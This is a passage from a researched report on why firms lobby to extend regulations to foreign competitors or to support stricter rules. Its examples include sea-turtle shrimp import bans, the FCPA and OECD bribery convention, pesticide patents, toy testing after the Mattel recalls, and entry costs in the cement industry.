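Four months later Congress passed Section 609, which bans imports of shrimp caught with gear that may harm sea turtles. NOAA Fisheries' *Shrimp Import Legislation for Sea Turtle Conservation* lists two exemptions, for countries that protect turtles comparably to the United States and for countries whose boats fish where turtles are not at risk. The shrimpers were therefore still resisting the domestic rule when Congress began to extend it to foreign fleets.

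The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre found the same kind of coalition behind other American laws. Her *Baptists and Bootleggers for the Environment* (1995) examined 13 laws that used import restrictions to make other countries adopt conservation measures. In these cases regulation had already put an American industry at a disadvantage, and the industry and environmental groups both wanted foreigners to follow the same rules. She concluded that the laws were not simply attempts to keep out foreign goods. Her later article, *Environmental Harm as Economic Subsidy*, adds that an industry may accept a rule at home only because it expects foreign competitors to face it too.

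The partners wanted different things from Section 609. A federal appeals court found in 2002 that the law's primary goal was to protect American shrimpers from unfair competition, according to WILDLEX's summary of *Turtle Island Restoration Network v. Evans*. The court therefore allowed imports of shrimp caught with the devices even if the exporting country didn't require them on all its boats. That is enough to equalise the cost of each shrimp sold in America, but it does less for turtles, because a country can send Americans the catch from a few boats with devices while the rest of its fleet fishes without them.

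### The WTO rulings and the exporters' response

The State Department at first applied the ban only to countries in the Caribbean and western Atlantic, where the turtles found in American waters migrate. Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, sued to widen it, and a fishermen's association from Georgia joined the suit. In December 1995 a trade court ordered the government to apply the ban to every country that caught shrimp, about 70 in total.

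India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and a panel ruled against the United States in April 1998. *The Murky Waters of International Environmental Jurisprudence* (Puls, 2015) describes the decision as another blow to the use of trade sanctions for the environment. In October the WTO's Appellate Body also ruled against the United States, but on narrower grounds. It accepted that a country could ban imports to conserve an exhaustible natural resource, including turtles, but objected to how the United States had treated the exporters. The United States had given Caribbean countries three years to adopt the devices and Asian countries about four months, and the State Department had refused shrimp caught with the devices if it came from an uncertified country.

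The United States kept Section 609 but changed how it applied the law. In July 1999 the State Department issued new guidelines that let exporters qualify with different measures if these protected turtles as effectively as the American programme did. It also offered technical help and sought a treaty with the Asian countries. Malaysia argued that the ban was still illegal, but the Appellate Body upheld the ban in October 2001. Chang (2013) calls the two Appellate Body reports the most important rulings to that date on environmental trade measures. They let American shrimpers keep a rule that foreign competitors had to follow, provided that the government applied it evenly.

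Losing access to the American market prompted some exporters to act. The State Department banned wild-caught Mexican shrimp in 2010 and lifted the ban within months, after Mexico improved its enforcement. American shrimpers, citing press reports from India and the Philippines, said both countries began work on adopting the devices after the United States refused their shrimp, according to National Fisherman's *Shrimpers demands action on turtle conservation standards*. In 2022 the State Department certified 36 nations and one other economy, though some qualified because their boats pose no threat to turtles. It suspended Peru's certification in 2025 because Peru lacked a robust turtle programme.

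The shrimpers gained much less than the turtles did. Section 609 exempts farmed shrimp, according to the Southern Shrimp Alliance, an association of American shrimpers. Imports now supply about 90 percent of the shrimp Americans eat, mostly from farms. Turtle excluder devices accounted for only a small part of the American boats' cost disadvantage, so requiring foreign trawlers to use them could not eliminate that disadvantage. The alliance later won tariffs on several countries' shrimp by arguing that exporters sold it below a fair price. In 2024 the alliance was still asking the State Department to enforce Section 609 more evenly.

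### Complaints about lost contracts

In the mid-1970s, investigations that grew out of Watergate revealed that American companies kept secret funds to bribe foreign officials. The aircraft maker Lockheed had paid Japan's prime minister. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977, which prohibits American companies, and foreign ones with shares listed in the United States, from giving foreign officials anything of value to win business. Listed companies must also keep accurate accounts, which makes such funds harder to hide.

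*Enforcing the FCPA* (Brewster 2017) reports that several heads of large companies told Congress a ban on bribing foreign officials would help them refuse demands for bribes. They were testifying because their own companies had made suspicious payments, so they had reason to sound repentant. The National Association of Manufacturers argued that a ban would not reduce the demands.

No other major exporting country had a similar law, and some, including Germany, let companies deduct bribes from their taxes. Aircraft makers, weapons makers and large construction firms complained most because they depended on foreign government contracts. In a government survey published in 1981, more than 30 percent of respondents that did business abroad thought American companies had lost business because of the ban. These were opinions rather than a count of lost contracts. A losing bidder rarely knows whether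 the winner paid a bribe, and these companies had an interest in blaming the law.

### Repeal or extension

Some companies wanted Congress to repeal the Act, while others, led by General Electric, wanted a treaty that would bind their foreign competitors. Brewster says that General Electric had come to believe it would do better in a world without bribery. Her account relies partly on interviews with people who had worked for the treaty, so it may make the company's motives look better than they were. General Electric had settled charges under the Act. The Sunlight Foundation's *Influence Abroad* (2016) notes that the US Chamber of Commerce and the manufacturers' association gave less support to the international effort than some individual companies did.

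The companies that wanted the Act repealed never succeeded, but weak enforcement gave them something close to repeal. From 1977 to 1996 the government brought only 40 cases under the Act, and the ten largest penalties averaged less than $10 million. Brewster argues that presidents kept enforcement weak on purpose, so that companies would tolerate the law while diplomats sought a treaty. The political scientist Ellen Gutterman thinks companies' losses would normally have led to repeal, but the Act survived because no politician could defend a vote to permit bribery. The two explanations are fairly compatible, since the moral objection made repeal difficult and weak enforcement made it less urgent.

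Extending bribery rules to foreign competitors was slow too. The Senate first asked for an international agreement in 1975. Talks at the United Nations failed, partly because governments disagreed about whether every payment to South Africa's apartheid government should count as illicit. Members of the world trade system refused to treat corruption as a trade issue.

In a 1988 trade law, Congress gave each side something. It narrowed the FCPA by making clear that a company was liable only if it knew about a bribe or deliberately ignored it, and by allowing payments that were legal under the host country's written laws. It also told the president to seek an agreement on bribery in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that included America's main competitors for contracts.

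### The OECD convention of 1997

The British, French and German governments feared that their companies would lose arms and construction contracts. OECD members did not agree even to recommend ending tax deductions for bribes until 1996. But the World Bank, which had long treated corruption as a political matter outside its remit, was starting to describe it as an economic problem. Bribery scandals at home also made it awkward for European governments to defend bribery abroad. Transparency International, a campaign group with founders from the World Bank, pressed them to sign. The International Chamber of Commerce, in which General Electric was a leader, did too.

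*Values and Interests* (Abbott and Snidal 2002) uses this campaign to argue that neither morality nor self-interest alone explains how such agreements come about. It models "value" actors, who think bribery is wrong, and "interest" actors, who want something from the rule, and shows how the two groups' different strategies shape the result. Unlike Yandle's bootleggers, General Electric did not need to hide its interest, because fair competition was a respectable argument in its own right.

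The convention, signed in December 1997, requires each member to make bribing foreign officials a crime and to help with other members' investigations. These terms matched what General Electric had asked for, but most governments did little to enforce their new laws. By 2014, well over half of the member countries had never prosecuted anyone for foreign bribery.

### Prosecuting foreign companies

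American prosecutors made up for some of this themselves. In 1998 Congress extended the FCPA to foreigners who act within the United States to further a bribe. From 1997 to 2016 the government brought 428 cases, and the ten largest penalties averaged $484 million. Seven of the ten were against foreign companies, including the German engineering company Siemens, which paid $800 million, and the French company Alstom, which paid $772 million. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2012) calculated that in 2011 non-American companies were 41 percent of those investigated but bore 72 percent of the penalties.

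Foreign companies may have paid larger bribes or had weaker compliance programmes, so these figures don't show that prosecutors treated them unfairly. Brewster thinks the convention made the prosecutions possible because other governments stopped obstructing American investigators and began sending them evidence. She also says a 2002 law against accounting fraud gave prosecutors better tools, so the convention accounts for only part of the increase.

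In *The Long Arm of the Law*, Kaczmarek and Newman (2011) tested whether American cases led other governments to act. Using several years of data, they compared countries whose companies American prosecutors had pursued with those whose companies they had not. With other differences held constant, the odds that a country enforced its own bribery law were about twenty times higher after an American case. For example, if a country had a 2 percent chance of starting to enforce its law in a given year, its odds would rise from 2 to 98 to 40 to 98, a chance of about 29 percent.

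The American cases may not have caused the whole increase. American prosecutors often work with foreign ones and may choose countries where a case is already under way. German police, for example, raided Siemens in 2006, two years before its American settlement. Even so, an increase this large suggests that the American cases pushed some reluctant governments to act.

### The pause of 2025

In February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to pause new FCPA investigations for 180 days, with individual exceptions, and to review existing ones. The White House's *Executive Order 14209* (2025) claims that enforcement "actively harms American economic competitiveness", the exporters' complaint in 1981. Trump called the FCPA a "horrible law" in 2012, so the order may reflect his own views more than companies' lobbying.

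The department ended the pause in June with new guidelines. Mondaq's *A Guide For Foreign Companies After FCPA Pause* lists the factors prosecutors must now weigh, including whether a bribe helped drug cartels, threatened national security or deprived identifiable American companies of a fair chance to compete. Under the last factor, a foreign company that beats an American bidder with a bribe is a higher priority for prosecutors than an American company that does the same to a foreign bidder. This suits American companies better than repeal or a treaty would, because it puts more pressure on their competitors than on them.

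The department has nevertheless pursued some American companies. It took action in three corporate cases in 2025. In one of them, the insurer Liberty Mutual avoided prosecution after reporting itself. According to McBride's *The State Of FCPA Enforcement*, the department's online list of corporate enforcement actions, last updated in July 2026, showed only one from that year. That case concerned Scoular, an American company whose customs brokers had bribed Mexican officials.

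*A Year Later* (Nephew, 2026) argues that the pause and staffing cuts weakened American enforcement and leadership against corruption. *Anticorruption Enforcement And The FCPA* (Foley Hoag, 2026) says that authorities in other countries are increasingly assertive in filling the gap. American companies have to obey those countries' laws when they do business there, so the rules their government spent twenty years promoting abroad now limit what they can gain from its leniency. The FCPA also remains in force, and a later administration could prosecute bribes paid during this one.

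Congress had already moved in the other direction in 2023, when it made it a crime for foreign officials to demand bribes from American companies, a practice executives had complained of in the 1970s. The Justice Department announced its first case under that law in November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026).

### Three ways to reach a foreign competitor

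| | Which foreign firms it reaches | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Import ban | Those that sell to the country imposing it | A market too valuable to lose |
| Treaty | Those based in member countries, wherever they compete | Each government enforcing the rule against its own companies |
| Prosecution | Those with shares or activities in the prosecuting country | Evidence and tolerance from other governments |

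An import ban is the quickest remedy because one legislature can pass it, but it doesn't affect competition in other markets. It could not have helped an American company that lost a contract in Saudi Arabia to a French one. A treaty can cover those markets, though the OECD convention took two decades and has no strong penalty for a government that ignores it. The Montreal Protocol, which DuPont wanted partly to bind European producers, addressed this weakness by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. Prosecution worked against Siemens and Alstom, but it is of little use against a company that has no ties to the United States and comes from a country outside the convention, such as China. AI companies have raised a similar concern about Chinese competitors.

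### When companies choose extension

Repeal is normally worth more to a company than extension, because it removes the cost of complying as well as the foreign competitors' advantage. Suppose a company loses $30 million a year in profit to exempt competitors and spends $10 million on compliance. Repeal would gain it $40 million, while complete extension would gain it $30 million. It should campaign for extension if

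chance of extension × $30 million > chance of repeal × $40 million

so extension has to be at least a third more likely to succeed. If instead the company lost $10 million to competitors and spent $30 million on compliance, extension would have to be four times as likely.

The bribery law resembles the first case. Refusing to pay a bribe costs nothing in itself, and the law hurt companies mostly because they lost contracts to competitors still willing to pay. A worldwide ban would also save all of them the money spent on bribes. Repealing the law would have required Congress to vote publicly to allow bribery. Companies that sold little to foreign governments had less to gain from a treaty and more reason to complain about the accounting rules, which may help explain why business groups stayed divided.

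Extending the rules to foreign fleets could not spare American shrimpers the cost of the devices and the lost catch. But an import ban offered them more than equal terms, since it could keep out all of a country's wild shrimp until its government complied. DeSombre suggested replacing the ban with a duty equal to what turtle protection cost American boats. Foreign fishermen could then have chosen between paying the duty and protecting turtles, and either choice would have offset the American shrimpers' disadvantage without shutting anyone out.

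## Which firms lobby for stricter rules

Cases such as tobacco and shrimp fishing cannot show how often companies ask for stricter rules, because historians and journalists tend to pick the companies that surprised them. Economists and political scientists have instead compared the positions of many firms at once. They find that support for strict rules is more common among large firms than among smaller firms with similar amounts of equipment, and more common among firms whose competitors would struggle to comply. But firms' positions vary far more than these characteristics can explain.

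### Size and fixed costs

Macedoni and Weinberger (2026), in *Lobbying for Regulations*, made the broadest attempt. Their model generalises the invented example of the $12 million rule to a market with many firms of different productivity. A higher fixed cost closes the least productive, and the largest survivors pick up the most customers. Macedoni and Weinberger (2024), in an earlier version of *Lobbying for Regulations*, derived the condition for a firm to profit from this. If the rule costs every firm the same, the condition comes down to

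firm's sales > average sales of firms in the market

If average sales are $25 million, a firm that sells $20 million loses from the rule and one that sells $100 million gains. A few very large firms pull the average up, so most firms lose. A rule that raises only per-unit costs, by the same proportion for every firm, leaves profits unchanged in the model because prices rise too, so no firm has a reason to lobby for it.

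To test this, Macedoni and Weinberger needed to know which side each firm took. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbyists to report the issues they worked on but not the position they took. Some state their position anyway, as in one report that reads "Worked in support of GMO labeling legislation". But searching for words like "support" would often give the wrong answer. One firm wrote "support" next to a Senate resolution that would have blocked an Environmental Protection Agency finding on greenhouse gases, so it was opposing regulation. Other reports contain the word "opposition" only because it is in the title of a bill.

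For the 2024 version, Macedoni and Weinberger read 3,086 reports themselves and sorted them into support for stricter rules, opposition and unknown. They trained an algorithm on 70 percent of them, tested it on the rest, and then used it to classify the reports they had not read. The 2024 version used more than 30,000 classified reports, and the 2026 version uses more than 20,000. They put the accuracy of their newest classification at 86 to 87 percent.

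In these newest results, a firm at the 75th percentile of sales is 12 percentage points more likely to support a stricter rule than a firm at the 25th percentile with the same amount of capital. The gap is wider in concentrated industries, where firms gain more from losing a competitor, and in industries where most compliance costs are fixed, such as pharmaceuticals and toys.

Among firms of similar size, those with expensive plants, heavy debt or equipment they cannot easily repurpose tend to oppose regulation. A chemical company with billions of dollars in specialised equipment may have to rebuild it to comply, while a company whose main asset is intellectual property can adapt more cheaply.

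The 12-point figure therefore probably overstates the gap between a typical large firm and a typical small one, because firms with more sales usually own more plant. The 2024 version, without holding capital constant, found that a firm with twenty times the sales of another was only about 0.4 percentage points more likely to support a rule. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the classification of reports also changed. The 2024 version also found the effect of size mainly among information and trade companies, which fits poorly with a theory of safety rules because many of those rules apply to manufacturers.

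Macedoni and Weinberger tested three other reasons why large firms might support regulation:

- They may lobby on a rule in order to shape it, so the economists took account of how much each firm spent on lobbying.
- They may want strict standards to advertise their quality, for which the economists used spending on research as a rough measure.
- They may want a good reputation, which the economists measured with ratings of firms' environmental and social conduct.

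Each factor tested was sometimes associated with support, but none weakened the link between firm size and support. The tests leave out several motives that mattered in individual cases. A large firm may want a single national rule or protection from lawsuits, or it may expect a worse law otherwise. If large firms face more lawsuits and sell in more states, size could predict their support even if they had no interest in driving small competitors out of business.

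### What a lobbying report can hide

Most lobbying reports don't reveal a position. The 2024 version began with 127,850 reports on relevant rules from publicly traded companies, and the algorithm could classify only about 34,000 of them. Of these, 33,203 supported stricter rules and 1,086 opposed them.

Companies are unlikely to favour 97 percent of the rules they lobby on. They probably state their support explicitly but use neutral terms, such as a bill number, when they oppose something. The algorithm may also have overcounted support. In the reports that the economists read themselves, only 79 percent of the clear positions were supportive, though those reports covered fewer topics.

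In data running from 1999 to 2020, Macedoni and Weinberger found that ExxonMobil favoured stricter rules in every report where they could determine its position. Yet the political scientist Amanda Kennard says the company denied the threat of climate change until 2014. Any reports in which it lobbied against climate rules in those years are presumably among those where its position could not be determined.

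Macedoni and Weinberger checked whether large firms were more likely to state a position. They found that small firms were over-represented among the clear reports, and concluded that their method, if anything, understates the effect of size. But well-known companies may also be more careful to hide their opposition, which this check doesn't rule out. That would make them appear more favourable to regulation than small companies that want the same thing.

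A company can also leave the opposition to its trade association, whose reports are not in the sample. The law blog post *Why Does Industry Always Attack New Rules?* (Legal Planet, 2016) suggests that associations sometimes fight rules that would do their members little harm, to get credit for fighting. Executives may go along to satisfy shareholders who misjudge the company's interests. A company may therefore seem more supportive of a rule in its own reports than it really is, and more opposed to it when its association speaks for it.

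The sample also has few small firms. Its companies averaged about $19 billion in annual sales, so the results provide little evidence about start-ups or family businesses, which are the most likely to close when fixed costs rise.

### Firms with cheaper ways to comply

Macedoni and Weinberger's theory applies even if a rule costs every firm the same, but many rules cost some firms more than others. Energy makes up about a fifth of the cost of smelting aluminium, so a limit on greenhouse gases costs a smelter that runs on coal power much more than one that runs on hydroelectric power. Alcoa, which relied mostly on hydroelectric power, was one of the most vocal supporters of the 2009 House bill on tradable emission permits. Its competitor Noranda, whose only smelter was in Missouri and got its power from a utility that burned almost nothing but coal, threatened to move to Mexico if the bill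 became law.

Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, built a model to explain such splits. Two firms sell the same product, and a rule adds a different per-unit cost to each. If A is the highest price any buyer would pay, then

firm's profit = (A + rival's added cost − 2 × own added cost)² ÷ 9

The firm gains only if its own added cost is less than half its rival's. Suppose A is $60:

| | Firm's profit | Rival's profit |
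|---|---|---|
| No rule | $400 | $400 |
| Rule adds $6 a unit for the firm and $10 for the rival | $374 | $235 |
| Rule adds $4 a unit for the firm and $10 for the rival | $427 | $215 |

A firm that can comply 40 percent more cheaply than its rival therefore still loses from the rule, though less than its rival does. A firm needs a larger advantage if foreign competitors escape the rule. With two such competitors in the market, its added cost must be less than a quarter of its domestic rival's for it to gain. The United States imported around 60 percent of its primary aluminium in 2009, so on this theory Alcoa must have expected a very large advantage over Noranda.

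Kennard also found signs that investors expected a few companies to gain. She compared manufacturers' share prices after the House vote with the prices predicted from the movement of the whole market. Prices fell on average, but in many industries a minority of companies did better than predicted.

She mainly tested whether a firm was more likely to support the bill if its competitors would find it expensive. She counted a firm as a supporter only if it both reported lobbying and publicly endorsed the bill. She could not observe competitors' costs directly, so she used their locations as a proxy. For each firm, she calculated the share of competitors in areas that relied heavily on coal for electricity and, as an alternative measure, the share in areas with coal reserves.

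Firms whose competitors were in coal areas were more likely to support the bill. A firm one standard deviation above the average on either measure was about 70 percent more likely than usual to support it. If 2 in 100 firms normally supported such a bill, between 3 and 4 in 100 of these firms would.

Kennard calls the result purely correlational, and part of it fits her model poorly. The model gives a firm's own cost twice the weight of its rival's, but in the data a firm's own location had little effect on its support. She takes this as evidence that relative costs matter more than absolute ones. But location may be a poor measure of a firm's own costs, because a company with an office in a coal area may have efficient factories or may manufacture elsewhere. Missing data reduced her sample from 8,216 firms to 2,722 in one analysis and 531 in the other.

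Her model also implies that firms that would gain from a rule may stay silent when the government doesn't want one. Their lobbying would achieve little, while opponents still have to spend money to keep the government against the rule. She found no significant lobbying in favour of climate rules under President George W. Bush, whose administration opposed them. Firms' silence in such years is therefore weak evidence that all of them oppose a rule.

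### Firms that invest first and lobby afterwards

Kennard mostly treats a firm's advantage as something it already has, such as newer equipment or a good location, but a firm can also create one. According to Macedoni and Weinberger's summary, Felix Grey's *Corporate lobbying for environmental protection* (2018) models a firm that invests in clean technology and then lobbies for stronger environmental protection to take market share from its rival.

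Kennard's formula shows why the order matters. Suppose a rule would add $10 to both firms' cost per unit. Each would earn $278 instead of $400, so both would oppose it. Now suppose one firm spends $50 on equipment that reduces its added cost to $4 per unit.

| | No rule | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firm does not invest | $400 | $278 |
| Firm invests $50 | $350 | $377 |

The firm would be best off if nobody had ever proposed the rule. But if it expects the rule to pass, it should invest, and once it has invested, it earns $27 more with the rule than without it. It will then lobby sincerely for a rule it originally hoped to avoid. A researcher who looked only at this later lobbying would see a firm with a clean product that benefits from regulation, and would miss that it had first preferred no rule.

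DuPont roughly fits this sequence, since it accepted stricter limits on CFCs as it spent more on substitutes. The electric utility Xcel Energy came to support stricter rules without planning to. According to Kennard, it opposed a renewable energy requirement that Colorado voters approved in 2004, then discovered that the requirement was a much heavier burden on its competitors' older gas plants. In 2007 it joined a successful campaign for a stricter requirement. Grey's model shows that investing and then lobbying can be profitable, but not how many companies do so deliberately.

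### Pesticide makers and their old products

In 2002 the chemical company Syngenta sued the Environmental Protection Agency for failing to ban a pesticide that it said was too dangerous for the environment. Syngenta had once held the patent on the pesticide and been its only seller. *For Safety or Profit?* (Perlman 2019) used the case to introduce a different kind of support for regulation, in which a company seeks stricter standards for its own product.

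A patent lets one company sell a pesticide at a high price. When it expires, other manufacturers can sell cheap copies, and the original company would rather sell farmers a newer pesticide still under patent. A ban on the old one removes the copies from the market. The company also loses its own sales of the old pesticide, but by then they earn it little.

The company can also seek the ban by choosing what information to give regulators. Regulators depend on manufacturers for much of what they know about a pesticide's risks, and they re-review old products as standards change. A manufacturer can send them worrying data about an old product. It can also withhold data, which may lead a cautious regulator to tighten the standard because it can't confirm that the product is safe. Even an entirely honest regulator may therefore ban the products that a company wants banned. Princeton SPIA's *Research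 & Policy Briefs* (2019) quotes Perlman's view that researchers have concentrated on companies that capture willing regulators and need to learn more about how producers use information.

Perlman tested her theory by tracking changes in American standards for farm chemicals over two decades. In her book, *Regulating Risk* (2023), she argues that health, safety and obsolescence alone cannot explain the pattern, and that companies won stricter standards by using their information rather than political power. According to the publisher's description, she also found companies using safety information this way in pharmaceuticals and chemicals.

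Separating profit from safety is the hardest part. Older pesticides are often more dangerous than newer ones, and scientists learn more about a product the longer people use it, so good reasons to restrict it may appear at about the time its patent expires. Perlman told Lab Manager, in *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains*, that her work "suggests this is largely about increasing profits". Even if she is right about the motive, the data may be accurate and the ban justified. Disclosing a real danger only after a patent expires is still useful, though the company should have disclosed it earlier.

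Farmers pay much of the cost of stricter pesticide rules. In 2007 Argentina complained at the World Trade Organization that rich countries' limits on pesticide residues in food discriminated against farmers in developing countries, who used older pesticides because they could not afford newer ones (*Rebecca Perlman, Regulating Risk*, a review of the book).

The evidence for this strategy is better for pesticides than for DuPont's CFCs. The pesticide case also shows another gap in the lobbying data, because a company that sends a regulator a safety study may never have to report it as lobbying.

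### How much these characteristics explain

| Characteristic of the firm | Likely position on a stricter rule | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High sales for the amount of capital it owns | Support, especially if the costs are fixed | American lobbying reports |
| Specialised plant or heavy debt | Opposition | American lobbying reports |
| Much lower compliance costs than its competitors | Support | The 2009 climate bill |
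| A patented replacement for an older product | Support for restricting the older product | American pesticide standards |

A firm's size alone predicts very little about its position. In the 2024 version of Macedoni and Weinberger's paper, sales accounted for about 0.1 percent of the variation in firms' recorded positions. Adding the firm's sector, the year and the topic of the rule raised this to about 15 percent. Some of the unexplained variation is error in classifying the reports. Kennard's results also leave much unexplained. Support for the 2009 bill was rare, so most firms did not publicly back it even when they had high-cost competitors.

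A firm can also have several of these characteristics at once. A large chemical manufacturer's sales predict support for stricter rules, but its plant predicts opposition. Its position may depend on whether a rule would require it to rebuild the plant.

These studies are better at comparing firms than at explaining why one firm changes its position. Philip Morris was the largest American cigarette maker both when it fought federal regulation and when it backed it, so its rank does not explain the change. Xcel went from opposing renewable energy requirements to campaigning for them in three years. Its relative costs explain the change only because it had misjudged them at first. A researcher who had measured them correctly in 2004 would have wrongly predicted that Xcel would support the requirements.

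## What safety and environmental rules did to large and small firms

Large companies are somewhat more likely than small ones to lobby for strict rules, but they could be wrong about whether a rule will help them. To find out, economists have compared profits, share prices and plant sizes before and after rules took effect. The best evidence of an advantage comes from an industry where a rule made new plants more expensive to build, which helped the firms already there. The evidence that rules favour large firms over small ones is more mixed, possibly because small firms are often exempt and inspectors may visit them less.

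### Toy testing after the Mattel recalls

In 2007 Mattel, the largest American toy maker, and its subsidiary Fisher-Price announced six recalls over lead paint, covering more than two million toys. Several dozen other companies also recalled products. Congress responded in 2008 with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act. The act set strict limits on lead and on phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic, and required companies of every size to have an independent laboratory test their products for children 12 and under.

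A test costs about the same however many copies of the toy a company makes. Compliance Gate's *CPSIA and ASTM F963-23 Product Lab Testing*, a guide from a company that sells compliance services, estimates the cost for two kinds of toy. Dividing by the number made gives the cost per toy:

| | Cost of testing | Per toy, 500 made | Per toy, 100,000 made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coated wooden blocks | $400 to $800 | $0.80 to $1.60 | Less than 1 cent |
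| Electronic dinosaur | $1,500 to $2,500 | $3 to $5 | 1.5 to 2.5 cents |

Even if the larger manufacturer tested the dinosaur ten times during its run, it would pay at most 25 cents per toy.

William John Woods, who made wooden toys in Maine, expected to pay far more than that. He sold about 2,000 toys a year, but the law counted each size and colour as a separate product. He told the radio programme The World that testing would cost him $30,000 a year, or $15 per toy. Woods and other small makers formed the Handmade Toy Alliance in November 2008 to lobby for an exemption.

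The law let a manufacturer test products in its own laboratory if it could show the Consumer Product Safety Commission that the laboratory was protected from pressure by the rest of the company. Mattel had pushed hard for this provision, according to Claims Journal (2009). In June 2009, Mattel agreed to pay a $2.3 million penalty for violating the ban on lead paint. Later that year, the commission approved seven Mattel laboratories, the first to qualify.

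Two more Mattel laboratories qualified in 2010, along with those of a packaging company and a Chinese printer. Any manufacturer could apply, but few could save money by running a laboratory. If outside tests cost $1,000 each, a laboratory that costs $1 million a year saves money only for a company that needs more than 1,000 tests a year. Mattel had run its own laboratories for about 25 years. Michael Green, who ran an environmental health group, argued in California Apparel News' *CPSIA Testing in Focus, Exemptions for In-House Labs* that the approval gave Mattel a competitive advantage because its competitors still had to buy outside tests.

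Congress eased the testing rules for small manufacturers in August 2011. A company with no more than $1 million in yearly sales could register with the commission and skip some outside tests for any product it made in quantities of 7,500 or fewer a year. Its products still had to meet the same safety limits, but CPSC's *Small Batch Manufacturers and Third Party* explains that the company could prove this more cheaply, for example by testing the toy itself. Outside tests were still required for lead in paint and for small parts in toys for children under three.

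The toy law clearly imposed a fixed cost that burdened small firms more than large ones. But Woods's $30,000 figure was a forecast, and nobody can tell from such complaints how many toy makers closed or how much business Mattel gained.

### Cotton dust and share prices

Share prices can show whether investors expected a rule to raise or lower a company's profits. Economists compare the change in a company's share price with the change predicted from the whole market's movement, and call the difference an abnormal return. Kennard used this method to study the 2009 climate bill.

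The best-known dispute over this method concerns cotton dust, which causes a lung disease called byssinosis. In 1978 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tightened its limits on the dust in textile mills. Yarn makers had to keep it below 200 micrograms per cubic metre of air. The industry challenged the standard in court, and the Supreme Court upheld it in June 1981.

In *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, Maloney and McCormick (1982) found that textile companies' shares had positive abnormal returns. They argued that a standard can raise the price of cloth by more than it raises costs at the mills that comply most cheaply. By contrast, the best estimate in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards* (Hughes, Magat and Ricks, 1986) was that cotton companies lost about 23 percent of their market value, and the paper found no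 advantage for the larger ones.

Feroz, Haag and Raab (1995) explain in *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation* that Maloney and McCormick used the monthly returns of 14 companies over twelve months around 1980, the year the standard took effect. Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, used daily returns around 17 events in the standard's development. Monthly returns reflect much more unrelated news than daily returns do, and the returns of 14 companies in one industry tend to move together, so one good year for textiles could look like an effect of the standard.

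The choice of events matters even more, because investors react to a rule before it takes effect. Suppose a mill would be worth $100 million without a rule, and investors see a 90 percent chance of one that would cost it $20 million. They will value the mill at $82 million. If the government then adopts a milder rule that costs the mill $15 million, its value rises to $85 million. Researchers who measured only that last change would find a gain of $3 million, although the mill is worth $15 million less than it would be without the rule.

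Hughes and colleagues therefore had the better design, but their 23 percent estimate is far from certain. None of the 17 events had a statistically significant effect by itself. Together, the events were consistent with anything from an insignificant loss to the full cost OSHA had originally estimated. Foreign competition supports their view that the industry lost, since imported cloth would have made it hard for American mills to raise prices.

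Feroz and colleagues used company accounts instead of share prices and found that surviving companies earned more from their resources after 1980, especially the large ones. Between 1974 and 1991, the number of small textile-mill companies in their database fell by 43 percent and the number of large ones by 24 percent. Among clothing makers, though, the two groups shrank about equally. The number of mill companies had been falling for years before the standard took effect, and some companies left the database because they merged or changed their main business. These figures are compatible with an advantage for large mills, but imports could explain much of the decline.

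### Small plants under the first pollution laws

Congress passed major laws on air pollution in 1970 and water pollution in 1972. If these laws favoured large plants, small plants should have declined relative to large ones in industries that spent a lot on pollution control, but not in others. To test this, the economist Peter Pashigian compared the 20 manufacturing industries that spent the most on pollution control relative to their output, such as copper and cement, with the 20 that spent the least, such as jewellery and book publishing.

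In the high-cost industries, small plants were gaining market share before the laws. Pashigian reports in *How Large and Small Plants Fare under Environmental Regulation* that their average share rose from 25 percent in 1958 to 30.2 percent in 1972, then fell back to 25 percent by 1977. In the low-cost industries, small plants' share rose slightly after 1972. The number of plants in the high-cost industries fell by 5.9 percent, even though output there grew faster than in manufacturing generally.

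After adjusting for changes in energy prices and workplace safety rules in the same years, Pashigian estimated that small plants would have had about 32 percent of these markets in 1977 without environmental regulation. The reversal after 1972 makes his case stronger than a simple decline would have, though the recession of the mid-1970s may also have hurt small plants in heavy industry more. He measured plants, not companies, so some of the small plants that closed may have belonged to large firms. He also could not tell whether the remaining plants became more profitable.

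Bartel and Thomas (1987), in *Predation through Regulation*, examined profits and wages directly. They separated a rule's direct effect on a firm, mainly the cost of complying, from the indirect effect of changes in its competitors' costs. They concluded that workplace safety and pollution rules had substantial indirect effects, which tended to favour large, unionised firms in the older industrial states at the expense of small, non-union firms in the South and West.

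### Cement and the cost of entry

A rule can also protect established firms from future competitors. Cement is heavy and cheap, so most of it travels less than 200 miles. A typical American regional market has only four producers, so one more plant noticeably affects prices.

The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 required every cement plant to obtain an operating permit, at a cost of roughly $5 million to $10 million. Anyone building a new plant also had to pay for extra environmental studies and certification, which industry sources put at another $5 million to $10 million. Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, counted 15 entries into the industry in the decade before 1990 and four in the years after.

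Ryan had no records of what it cost to enter, so he inferred it from firms' behavior. If a new plant would earn a healthy profit over its life but few firms build one, entry must cost more than most firms can expect to recover. He estimated that the average cost of entry rose by 22 percent, from about $183 million to $223 million. He then simulated a market with two established firms and two potential entrants, first at the old entry cost and then at the new one.

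| | Old entry cost | New entry cost |
|---|---|---|
| Periods with four competing firms, out of 200 | 132 | 78 |
| Average price per ton | $66.82 | $68.36 |
| Larger established firm's lifetime profit | $549 million | $580 million |

Ryan estimated that the larger firm gained $32.9 million, which left it at least $20 million better off after paying for its own permit. Cement buyers lost about $62 million. In a simulated market that had no plants yet, producers' profits fell because every firm had to pay the higher entry cost. An official estimate that counted only the price of permits would have shown a loss for established firms, even though the larger one gained.

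Ryan's estimate of the added entry cost, about $40 million, is at least four times what industry sources said certification would cost. He had no unregulated cement markets for comparison, and anything else that discouraged new plants after 1990 would appear in his estimate as an effect of the law. For these reasons, the size of the effect is less believable than its direction.

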